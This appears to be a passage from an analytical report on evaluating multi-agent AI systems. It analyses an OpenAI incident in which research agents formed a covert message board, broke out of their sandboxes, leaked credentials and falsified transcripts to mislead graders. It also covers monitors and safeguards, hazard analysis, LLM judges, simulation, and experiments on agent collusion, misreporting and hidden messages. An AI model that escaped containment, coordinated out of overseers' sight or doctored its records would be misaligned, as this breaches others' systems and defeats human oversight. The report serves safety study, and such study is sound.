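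Training may also explain why the board came back so soon. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the notes but didn't change the model's parameters, so the model kept anything it had learned in training about contacting other agents. OpenAI says only that this training likely made an improvised board a more obvious idea. The agent that started the main board in July did not know that others had begun a smaller one hours earlier, so its behaviour fits a habit learned in training better than imitation of those agents.

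### Transcripts as evidence

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, a copy of the board's contents and roughly $400,000 worth of free model use, but no payment. They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The agreed scope covered only the period from 26 June, so it left out the board's first weeks. It also excluded the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

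The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model some of the attacking agents had also used. They overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. The researchers did not catch the agents lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had happened. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the attack.

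OpenAI's selection of transcripts limited what the researchers could find at first. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later traced a sample of messages about the attack and found that only about a quarter were written by agents whose transcripts were in that set. The researchers did not learn that agents had falsified records until they received a nearly complete set on the third visit.

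Some agents tampered with their transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. A tampered transcript could show one command when another had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one known case and a careful forgery would be harder to spot.

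OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, because the outside researchers guess that a grading model would have read the same transcripts they did. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that it did not share, but neither account mentions one.

A second, independent record helps here. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent for another six, so they estimate that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The board's contents were also open to doubt, because agents had administrator rights over Artifactory before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but the researchers saw no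 successful attempt to delete or change a message.

### Which method could have found which cause

| Cause | What could have found it |
|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory and nearby systems | Conventional security review |
| One credential shared by many workloads | Conventional security review |
| Tasks that have no solution | Checking the benchmark before use |
| A growing tendency to probe and to contact other agents | Testing distributions of behaviour during training |
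| A message board spanning many separate runs | Simulation with many agents, or monitoring across runs |
| Alerts that led to no halt | No technical method |

The shared credential was the easiest to find, because anyone reading the configuration would have seen it. The flaws were harder to find, because most were still unpublished and a dependency scan would have missed them. Penetration testers might have found them, and OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly to look for such flaws.

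A conventional review could also have shown that agents in separate sandboxes were able to write to the same repository, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance warns of this kind of link. There is therefore a good case that the incident was an ordinary failure of isolation and needs no new methods to explain it. If OpenAI had removed every shared place to write, no board could have formed, and on 20 July it did cut its research sandboxes off from Artifactory completely. But the agents needed packages, and a reviewer who noted that they could leave one another messages would have had little reason to expect them to do so, or to think it would matter. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it dealt with the flaws and the credential, which a review would have listed as defects. Agents could still create folders whose names others could read, which was enough for a new board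 to form.

Agents created the first board by writing files with a credential OpenAI had given them, where it allowed them to write, so they exploited no vulnerability. In the transcript of a single run, this looks like a stray note. It becomes alarming only when someone compares runs and sees that agents on unrelated tasks are reading one another's notes, and that more of them do so every week.

Testing agents individually would probably have missed it as well. Suppose, for example, that one agent in 10,000 would start a board on its own. A test of 100 separate agents would have a 99% chance of finding none, while a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Once a board exists, the behaviour depends on how readily other agents join it, and testing agents that have no board to join cannot measure that.

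When OpenAI reviewed the training run, it found that unauthorised communication between agents had stayed at a roughly constant rate. Only the more serious forms, such as passing data that an agent was not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A test that counted every instance equally would not have detected this rise.

Unsolvable tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is an association, but the agents' written reasoning supports a causal reading, since many turned to the board after concluding that their task was impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

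### Why the early signals led to no halt

OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June, 14 days before the attack began, responders correctly identified the board. On 5 July staff found that someone or something had taken over Artifactory at administrator level, and they treated it as a security breach to repair. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then grasp the board's existence and significance, even though responders had described it eight days earlier.

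OpenAI's staff detected the behaviour, but what they learned in one week did not reach the people making decisions in the next, and nobody with the power to stop the runs put the observations together. Part of the reason may be that, as OpenAI writes, such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. ExploitGym may have made this worse, because it tests how well a model can hack, so responders could easily have mistaken network probing for part of the test. OpenAI had also aimed its monitoring of agents' reasoning mainly at internal coding work, not at training and evaluation runs like these.

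The reasons for the 27 June decision remain unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's account contains essentially nothing about its employees' reasoning. Time pressure is one possible reason. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report based on internal emails and unnamed employees. According to the Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to meet release dates. The report describes the company's priorities at the time, but it does not show what the on-call staff were thinking in June.

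In June, the run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed that default, and the teams on call are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### OpenAI's test of its own safeguards

OpenAI ran the agents in the evaluation without the protections it puts on its public products, because it wanted to measure the agents' full hacking ability. It claims that those protections would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI tested this claim itself after the incident, and describes the main experiments as preliminary. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

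Part of the claim concerns classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, which OpenAI says would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work. That is very plausible, and the outside researchers also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so a classifier that flags both the assigned work and the break-in does not distinguish between them.

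OpenAI also built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It reports that the rate "can drop" to less than one hundredth of the original when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, but gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. Even if the figure holds, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. This calculation is crude because agents joined in response to one another, so with far fewer willing agents the board might never have grown, or a handful might have been enough to start it. OpenAI does not say whether the agents it tested could communicate.

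The third safeguard is a second model that reviews tool calls before they run. In OpenAI's experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But it reviews calls that need elevated permissions, and the May notes needed none, so it might not have reviewed them. OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal across tens of thousands of agents.

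In a later, more demanding test, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI expanded this system after the incident, so the result doesn't show how well its July safeguards worked. Its engineers also already knew what the attack looked like, so the replay shows only that the system can recognise a known case. An alert is useful only if people act on it, and the alert of 27 June came far earlier than the one in the replay.

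An incident in September is better evidence because nobody knew of it in advance. During a training run, a model got onto the internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

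## Choosing what to measure: hazards that arise between components

Engineers can define in advance what it means for an agent to reach the internet from a closed sandbox, so they can write an alarm for it. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory were harder to catch because they did not fit the company's usual categories of incident. To measure a behaviour, someone must first write a rule that separates the runs that contain it from those that don't.

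This work is necessary because the result of a test for "no unexpected behaviour" depends on how strictly the tester interprets "unexpected". With about 4 × 10²¹ possible tool sequences, nearly every long run of the refund service is new in some detail, so a strict tester would fail nearly all of them. A lenient tester would pass the precedent loop, because the designers expected the decision agent to follow precedent. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell analysts to keep words such as "unsafe" and "unintended" out of hazard descriptions, since these words leave open which condition the analysts want to prevent.

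The choice of measure also affects which system looks safest. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings. The benchmarks covered different risks, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is faulty.

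### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives engineers a procedure for deciding what to look for. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. In one of the handbook's examples, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry in Washington state, the devices worked exactly as designed and disabled all the rental cars, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

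Analysts begin by naming the losses, meaning outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the shop, these could be money paid out against its policy (L-1) and the trust of customers whom it wrongly refuses (L-2). Next come the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise having no more than about seven to ten, without reference to causes or single components, because naming a cause this early can make analysts overlook others. Two are enough here:

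- H-1: The service pays refunds that the written policy forbids [L-1].
- H-2: The service refuses refunds that the written policy grants [L-2].

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the service must not pay refunds the policy forbids. A second constraint is that if the service does pay such refunds, the shop must detect them and stop them from leading to more.

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of the control actions each controller sends downwards and the feedback it receives from below. Each controller chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the current situation. In the refund service, an operations manager at the top sets the policy and can reverse decisions. The decision agent, below the manager, has two control actions. It approves refunds, which the payment agent then pays, and it writes case records to the note store.

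This diagram shows two weaknesses. First, the manager hears about H-2 but almost nothing about H-1, because customers whom the service wrongly refuses will complain, while those it wrongly pays have no reason to. Second, the decision agent's only feedback on its past decisions comes from records it wrote itself.

### Unsafe actions and the scenarios behind them

For every control action, the analysts consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas describe these categories as provably complete.

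| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a refund | When the policy grants it [H-2] | When the policy forbids it [H-1] | Before the intake agent has confirmed the order [H-1] | Not applicable, since approval is a single act |
| Keep a record as precedent | When the manager has corrected a decision [H-1, H-2] | When the recorded approval broke the policy [H-1] | Before anyone has checked the decision [H-1] | After the policy has changed [H-1, H-2] |

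Each entry has to state the actual context that makes the action unsafe, not what the controller believes the context to be. Analysts consider the controller's beliefs in the last step, when they work backwards from an unsafe action to the scenarios that could cause it.

Suppose the analysts start from the unsafe action "the decision agent approves a refund when the policy forbids it". One possible cause is that the agent has a faulty process model and treats such refunds as allowed, because the records it retrieved show approvals in similar cases. Leveson and Thomas require a scenario that involves bad feedback to also explain how the feedback became bad. Here, the records are bad because the decision agent wrote them after earlier out-of-policy approvals and nobody checked them. Those approvals are the same unsafe action the analysts started from, so the scenario is a loop.

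*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of this step, partly so that analysts can review whether their scenarios are complete. It covers four places where control can break down. The decision agent may misapply the policy even when its records are sound, which is the 1% error rate a. The agent may also act on bad records. The manager's correction may never reach the note store, or it may arrive and change nothing because the agent derives the same rule again from other records, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou described.

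This derivation is weak evidence that analysts would find the loop unprompted, because it started with the loop already known. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything older methods found, and more, in every comparison, but they developed the method. Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for controlling AI agents in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

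STPA also does not estimate likelihood. It is deliberately a worst-case method, and its control structure cannot be run as a simulation. The shop can use it to learn that precedent can reinforce itself and which link is responsible, but not whether b is 0.1 or 0.9.

### A trial on an AI laboratory

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried STPA and two related methods on a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They reconstructed the company from legislation and from documents published by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

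System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method, looks for gaps in published safety rules. These rules name an officer who can authorise a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody with the corresponding power to restrict its use. A company may have such a person without mentioning them in its publications.

The STPA listed six losses, eight hazards and seven control actions. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance sorted them into some 30 types. In one scenario, the oversight team shuts down an agent too late because the decision procedure is slow or the warning signal arrives late. The Hugging Face incident fits this scenario, since OpenAI stopped the evaluation three weeks after its responders had identified the message board. However, the scenario is so general that many incidents would fit it.

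The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation while every control works as designed. One of its four findings, which Carlucci and colleagues call "codebase saturation", closely resembles the precedent loop. The agent writes code, developers merge it, and the agent reads the merged code as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and review standards come to reflect the agent's own judgements, including any systematic bias that those tests should catch.

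Their trial showed that the methods can identify specific hazards from public information, which they had doubted. They discarded two FRAM patterns, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality. They had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the remaining hazards occurs, and they declined to rank them. The list therefore gives only candidates for measurement. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and that relying on a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

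### How interactions fail, and what it looks like

A list of known failure types helps analysts check their scenarios for gaps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types by the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where their designers want them to compete or check one another.

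Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two GPT-3.5 models trained on different driving conventions. One had learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old and the researchers built in the clash, so the failure rate does not predict anything about current systems. But each convention works well among drivers who share it, so testing either model in its own country would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

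Other failures don't depend on the agents' goals. In a cascading error, one component's mistake spreads through the components that rely on it. In feedback through shared state, the system's past output affects its future output. Hammond and colleagues list error propagation and feedback loops as risk factors that can contribute to any of their three failure types.

| Failure | Example in the refund service | Observable sign |
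|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The intake agent writes dates day first and the decision agent reads them month first | Joint tasks fail although each agent passes alone, and succeed once both use one convention |
| Conflict | A customer's own agent appeals against every refusal and the decision agent answers every appeal | Long exchanges cost both sides and leave the outcome unchanged |
| Collusion | An auditing agent passes whatever the decision agent approves | The auditor passes even planted bad cases, and does so less often when it cannot see the other agent's messages |
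| Cascading error | The intake agent records $5 as $50, and later agents act on it | Later components err much more often after an upstream error than without one |
| Feedback through shared state | Out-of-policy approvals become precedents | The error rate climbs as the store ages and drops when someone empties it |

Most of these signs come from comparing the full system with a version that has one link cut. The difference in a measured rate between the two versions is that link's interaction effect. With b at 0.9, the refund service's error rate settles at 10% with its notes and 1% without them, so the note store's interaction effect is 9 percentage points. If the error rate were high and stayed the same without the notes, the decision agent itself would probably be the cause.

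The shop can make this comparison because it runs all the agents. It would be less able to do so if customers began sending their own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that interactions across organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

### Building an indicator

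To turn a hazard into a number, the shop needs an indicator, a quantity computed from trajectories that shows whether the behaviour occurred and how strongly. These choices would work for H-1:

| Part | Choice for the refund service |
|---|---|
| Event | The service pays a refund although the case file fails a condition of the policy in force at that moment |
| Unit of count | Cases |
| Time window | The latest complete round, at least 30 rounds after starting with an empty store |
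| Threshold | 2% of cases |
| Judge | A model that sees the case file and the policy but not the notes, with clerks checking a sample |

The event definition limits the judge to what the file contained at the time, so later evidence doesn't turn a reasonable approval into an error. Some conditions require judgement, such as whether a story about a damaged parcel is credible. The shop could count such a condition as failed if two clerks, working separately and without the notes, would both reject the story.

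The same losses can produce very different rates, depending on the unit. If the service approves half its cases, a rate of 10% of cases is 20% of approvals. At 20 tool calls per case, it is only 0.5% of tool calls, which would probably worry nobody.

The window has to be long enough for the loop to develop, since a test of the first round would show 1%. The indicator uses only the latest round because the average over the first ten rounds would be 4.1%, although the service would by then have reached 6.5%.

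The threshold depends on how much the shop can afford to lose. With refunds capped at $50, bad approvals in 2% of 5,000 daily cases cost at most $5,000 a day. The shop should set the threshold before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the service passes. At this threshold, the decision agent passes when tested with an empty store, but the full service fails.

Leveson and Thomas also recommend monitoring the assumptions on which a system's safety depends, which can give earlier warning. The air traffic system over Überlingen, Germany, was meant to have two controllers on duty, but this had not been true at night for some time before two aircraft collided there in 2002. The refund service depends on the records that the decision agent retrieves being sound. If the shop measures the share of retrieved approvals that broke the policy, it can detect a rise in one round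 before the rise affects the next round's decisions.

### When the judge makes mistakes

No shop can afford to have clerks check 5,000 cases a day, so a language model will probably label most of them. Its mistakes bias the measured rate. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly out-of-policy cases that the judge flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true rate, the judge will on average flag a share

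q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

of cases. The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 5.75% of cases when the true rate is 1%, and 12.5% when the true rate is 10%. A tenfold increase in the true rate therefore only roughly doubles the measured rate. With this judge, even a perfect service would fail the 2% threshold, because false alarms alone would put the measured rate at 5%. The correction recovers the true rates. For example, a measured rate of 12.5% gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.10.

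But the correction depends on accurate estimates of Se and Sp, and to get them the shop needs clerks to label some cases independently. When errors are rare, specificity matters most because nearly all cases are sound. If the specificity is really 94% and the shop assumes 95%, a true error rate of 1% comes out as 2.3% and the service wrongly fails. Even with 500 sound cases labelled by clerks, the estimate of specificity has a standard error of about one percentage point. The clerks must also check cases the judge did not flag, to find out how many errors it misses. If Se and Sp add up to 1, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

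The formula also assumes that the judge's accuracy stays constant, which may not hold in a system with memory. Suppose the judge could read the notes and, like the decision agent, came to accept the bad precedents, so that its sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%. At a true rate of 10%, it would flag 8.5% of cases, and the correction with the old values would give 4.7%, less than half the true rate. Hiding the notes from the judge removes this influence, but not blind spots that the judge shares with the decision agent. Asadolahi and colleagues had two models judge their own answers, and the models' sensitivities were only 69% and 59%.

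A judge is therefore another component with hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a language-model tool for hazard analysis. The hazards identified included unlogged model calls and tampered descriptions that steer the result. In the shop's case, a customer's message could contain text meant to influence the judge. The judge's supplier could also update the model and change both error rates, which the shop might mistake for a change in the refund service. The shop could guard against this mistake by recording the judge's version and repeating the clerks' check after each update.

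### Hazards that nobody listed

A list of hazards covers only what its writers thought of, and the most troubling behaviour may be something nobody imagined. STPA partly addresses this by describing hazards as outcomes. An indicator for out-of-policy payments registers them even when nobody foresaw their cause. OpenAI could likewise have counted how often an agent read a file written by an agent on another task, without foreseeing a message board. Such indicators would still miss a kind of loss that nobody had listed, or the early stage of a behaviour that has not yet caused a loss.

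Open-ended trajectory review can find some of these. Reviewers read whole runs without a checklist and note anything that puzzles them. If a clerk needs ten minutes to read a case, reading 1% of the refund service's daily cases takes about eight hours. Over a month, a behaviour that occurs in one case per 1,000 would have a 78% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. The clerk still has to recognise it, which is difficult if each run looks harmless alone, as the early notes in Artifactory did. Reviewers should therefore also read groups of runs that used the same shared state. Models can read far more than people, but they made errors in the Hugging Face investigation, so people would have to check their work.

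Anomaly search, which engineers also use on live systems, reduces the number of trajectories people have to read. A program compares each trajectory with a baseline, the recorded distribution of earlier behaviour, and flags those with unusual features, such as a rare sequence of tools. If it flags 1% of ordinary cases, the clerks have 50 more cases a day to read. It would probably miss the precedent loop, because a bad approval uses the same tools in the same order as a good one. If engineers keep updating the baseline with recent cases, a slow rise in bad approvals becomes part of what counts as normal. Codebase saturation has the same effect on code review.

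These searches find candidates for new indicators. Li and colleagues describe one failure that would be easy to overlook beforehand. When an agent's context fills up, routine summarising can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then acts without confirmation. Once a reviewer has noticed this in a single run, engineers can define the event as an action without the required confirmation after a summary. They should then measure its rate on fresh runs, because the run in which the reviewer noticed it was not chosen at random.

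## Simulating the whole system over time

The shop's indicator counts bad approvals at least 30 rounds after the refund service starts with an empty store. To get that data from the live service, the shop would have to pay out real money while the error rate climbed. A simulation can supply the data before launch by running the system's components in an artificial world where engineers control the customers, outside services and passage of time. It carries state over from one case to the next, as the live service would.

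Simulation also makes bad approvals easier to count. Because the shop writes the simulated cases, it can decide beforehand which refunds the policy forbids. It can then count how many of those were approved, without a judge whose false alarms might outnumber the real errors.

### Choices that change the result

Engineers first have to decide which components to run as they are. The decision agent needs its real model, prompt and retrieval software, because b depends on all of them. A few lines of ordinary code can stand in for the payment agent, since nothing it does affects later decisions.

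Running the decision agent on a smaller model would save a lot of money, but it could also remove the behaviour the shop is looking for. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a warehouse in which one agent fetches items and a faster one packs them. The packing agent earned points for each completed operation and lost points while idle. It left its role to fetch items itself in nine of ten runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of ten runs on GPT-4o-mini.

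Simulated customers can be recorded requests or models. Recorded requests keep the real mix of cases but can't react to a refusal. They are good enough for studying the precedent loop, which needs only ordinary requests, but they would miss what happens if customers tell one another which stories get a refund. To study that, the shop would need models to play the customers, each with a goal and a memory. The measured rate would then depend partly on the goals the shop had written.

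The simulation also needs stand-ins for outside services, and these should sometimes fail. Engineers inject faults, such as a tracking page that times out, a case record that reaches the store late, or a bad approval planted among the notes. Injected faults show how the system responds to a problem, but not how often the problem will arise.

The schedule can also hide the live service's timing differences. If the simulator finishes each case before it starts the next, every record reaches the store in time for the next decision. The initial state matters at least as much. A simulation that begins with an empty store and stops after one round only repeats the release test that showed a 1% error rate.

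A world is one complete run, from the initial state to the last simulated round. The cases within a world share a store, so a few bad approvals on the first morning can raise the error rate for every case that follows. Engineers therefore need several worlds for each condition, and they have to count worlds rather than cases when calculating sample size.

The log should include the records the agent retrieved for each decision as well as the answer it gave. With only the answers, engineers would see the rate rise but could not trace one bad approval to an earlier one.

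These simulations are expensive, which tempts engineers to stop early. A copy of the service at a tenth of its size, with 500 cases a round, makes 300,000 tool calls in 30 rounds. Simulating ten worlds with notes and ten without would take six million. Shrinking the service can also distort the result. The closest records in a smaller store resemble the new case less, so the agent may follow them less.

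### Changing one link

To measure an interaction effect, engineers run two sets of simulated worlds that use the same models and prompts but differ in one link. Both sets should receive the same customers in the same order and, where the software allows it, the same random draws. Much of the random variation then affects both sets equally and cancels out when engineers subtract one set's results from the other's.

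*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes making comparisons of this kind the core of safety research on groups of agents. "Microphysics" is the paper's name for the local rules under which one agent's output becomes another's input. The paper suggests varying who can address whom, which outputs each agent sees and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, what they remember, and the tools and scoring rules around them. These are all design choices, so an engineer who finds that one of them causes a failure can usually change it.

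The procedure starts with a named risk and a precise guess about which local rules are enough to produce it. Researchers build those rules into a simulation and check whether the risk appears. If it does, they test remedies in the same simulation and then compare the results with data from deployed systems. The simulation alone cannot provide that comparison, particularly if agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

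Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the approach with an unpublished experiment on herding. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and chose which to endorse. The researchers either hid the count of earlier endorsements, let it build up naturally or set it themselves. They reshuffled the feed each time. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions and did not choose items far down the feed, however popular those items were. Within the first few positions, an item with some endorsements did better than one with none, but further endorsements made no systematic difference.

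They conclude that position in the feed governs collective attention, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Because the feed was reshuffled, a preference for the top slots led agents to different items. Position can make agents converge only if many of them see the same items at the top. This would happen in a feed ranked by popularity, where endorsed items would rise to the top and collect more endorsements. Reshuffling prevented this feedback. Repeating the experiment with popularity ranking would measure how much herding the feedback produces.

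Cutting a link can also change more than the engineers intended. Switching off the refund service's notes, for example, removes the decision agent's sound precedents along with the bad ones and shortens its prompt. Suppose, contrary to the earlier numbers, that sound precedents help, and the agent errs in 3% of cases with no records but 1% with only sound ones. If the full service's error rate settles at 10%, the notes as a whole add 7 percentage points, but the bad precedents add 9.

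The decision agent both reads from the store and writes to it, so for a better comparison, engineers can stop the writing and give the agent a fixed set of checked records to read. This removes only the feedback and keeps the prompt's length and its good examples.

### The refund service with and without its notes

With the original numbers, the error rate stays at a = 1% when the notes are off. When they are on, it follows the recurrence from earlier. The interaction effect in round t is the difference between the two:

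a(1 − bᵗ)/(1 − b) − a = a(b − bᵗ)/(1 − b)

With b at 0.9, the two rates separate as follows.

| Last round simulated | Error rate with notes | Error rate without notes | Interaction effect (percentage points) | Share of the eventual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.7 | 19% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 5.5 | 61% |
| 30 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 | 95% |

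If the simulation stopped after two rounds, the service would pass under the shop's 2% threshold. If it stopped after three, the service would fail, but the problem would look mild. After three rounds, a service with b at 0.38 has an error rate of 1.5% and one with b at 0.9 has a rate of 2.7%, although the first will settle at 1.6% and the second at 10%.

How many rounds the shop must simulate depends on what it is trying to measure. To come within 5% of its settled rate, the service needs 4 rounds if b is 0.38, 14 if b is 0.8, 29 if b is 0.9 and 59 if b is 0.95. The strongest loops take the longest to reach their full effect, so a horizon that is more than long enough for a weak loop will be too short for a strong one.

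Engineers can check whether a simulation runs for enough rounds by starting it both below and above the long-run rate of bad approvals. Alongside the worlds that start with an empty store, they run others whose notes come from a round in which 20% of cases ended in a bad approval. The rate rises towards 10% in the first set and falls towards 10% in the second. After ten rounds the two rates are still far apart, at 6.5% and 13.5%. After 30 they are 9.6% and 10.4%, so the shop can be fairly confident that neither will change much more.

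Prepared stores also make it possible to estimate b after a single round. The next round's error rate is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20, or 19%, with the store from the 20% round, and 1% with an empty store. Dividing the 18-point difference by 20 points gives b = 0.9.

The shortcut works only if the response is linear and the planted notes resemble those the agent would write itself. A long simulation doesn't depend on either assumption. Shao and colleagues' simulated service agent behaved steadily until it collapsed at round 60, and neither the shortcut nor a 30-round simulation would have predicted the collapse.

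### Fifteen group failures

Huang and colleagues built small simulations of 15 ways groups of agents can fail. Each simulation has a fixed task and an indicator defined in advance. They ran most conditions between three and ten times.

| Failure | Simulated task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | Collusion in 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs under three prompts |
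| Priority monopolisation | Three agents queue for cheap computing time | In 4 of 6 runs, the first agent moved one rival ahead of the other |
| Task avoidance | Three agents share out tasks of unequal appeal | The team failed to cover every task in 9 of 18 runs |
| Misreporting | One drone relays map values to another | 72 of 128 reports were false, with some in all 8 runs |
| Exploiting private information | A supplier bargains with a buyer | A supplier that knew the buyer's limit took up to 68% of the available gain |
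| Majority sway | A group advises a decision-maker | Wrong decision in 6 of 10 runs of one task and 7 of 16 of another |
| Deference to authority | A medical team includes a mistaken senior clinician | Wrong plan in 0 of 10 runs without a label of seniority, 10 of 10 with it |
| Failure to converge | Three agents with clashing customs plan a festival | Without a mediator, 2 of 3 runs never reached the agreement threshold; with one, all 3 did |
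| Clinging to instructions | Traders receive bad news about a stock they were told to hold | Only 1 of 12 runs changed course early |
| Failure to ask | Travel and trading agents receive ambiguous requests | No agent asked for clarification in 12 runs |
| Poor division of work | An allocator splits a report among three workers | Overlap scores from 1 to 8 out of 10 in 18 runs |
| Leaving a role | A packing agent loses points while idle | 9 of 10 runs on one model, 0 of 10 on another |
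| Overuse of a shared resource | Five agents request computing power from one server | Requests exceeded capacity under all three prompts |
| Hidden messages | One agent tries to pass a number through a filter | No success in 10 runs |
| Drift in meaning | Product facts pass through three agents into an advertisement | Average drift between 5.7 and 7.3 out of 10 for five products |

They name GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as participants, all far behind the current leading models. They name no model for the experiments on collusion, majorities or authority, so it is unclear which systems produced those rates.

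The experiment on ambiguous requests comes closest to the working definition of emergence, because it compares a model alone with the same model in a system. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o on its own responded to four ambiguous requests by seeking clarification, but one of those replies, to a request to invest $1,000 in "ARK Fund", gave general investment advice without asking which fund the user meant. As the first agent in a chain, GPT-4o never asked for clarification. When asked to plan a trip to "Springfield", for example, it picked one. The model's role prompt also changed when it joined the chain, so the chain may not be the whole cause.

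### Prices that stop falling

In the collusion experiment, each unit cost the sellers $10. In every round, the seller with the lowest price made the sale, and sellers who tied for lowest split the profit. Sellers could send one another short public messages. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices trended upwards over the ten rounds or the winning price stayed at $15 or more.

Sellers can earn more by keeping prices high than by undercutting each other. If all three hold at $15, each earns a third of $5 per round, or about $16.70 over ten rounds. A seller who undercuts to $14 earns $4 in the first round. If the others respond by cutting to $11 and everyone stays there, it earns a third of a dollar in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of $7. The prospect of a price war can therefore keep prices high without an agreement. In one published run, however, the sellers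 colluded explicitly. They agreed on $15 in the first round and later wrote of wanting to "avoid any unnecessary competition".

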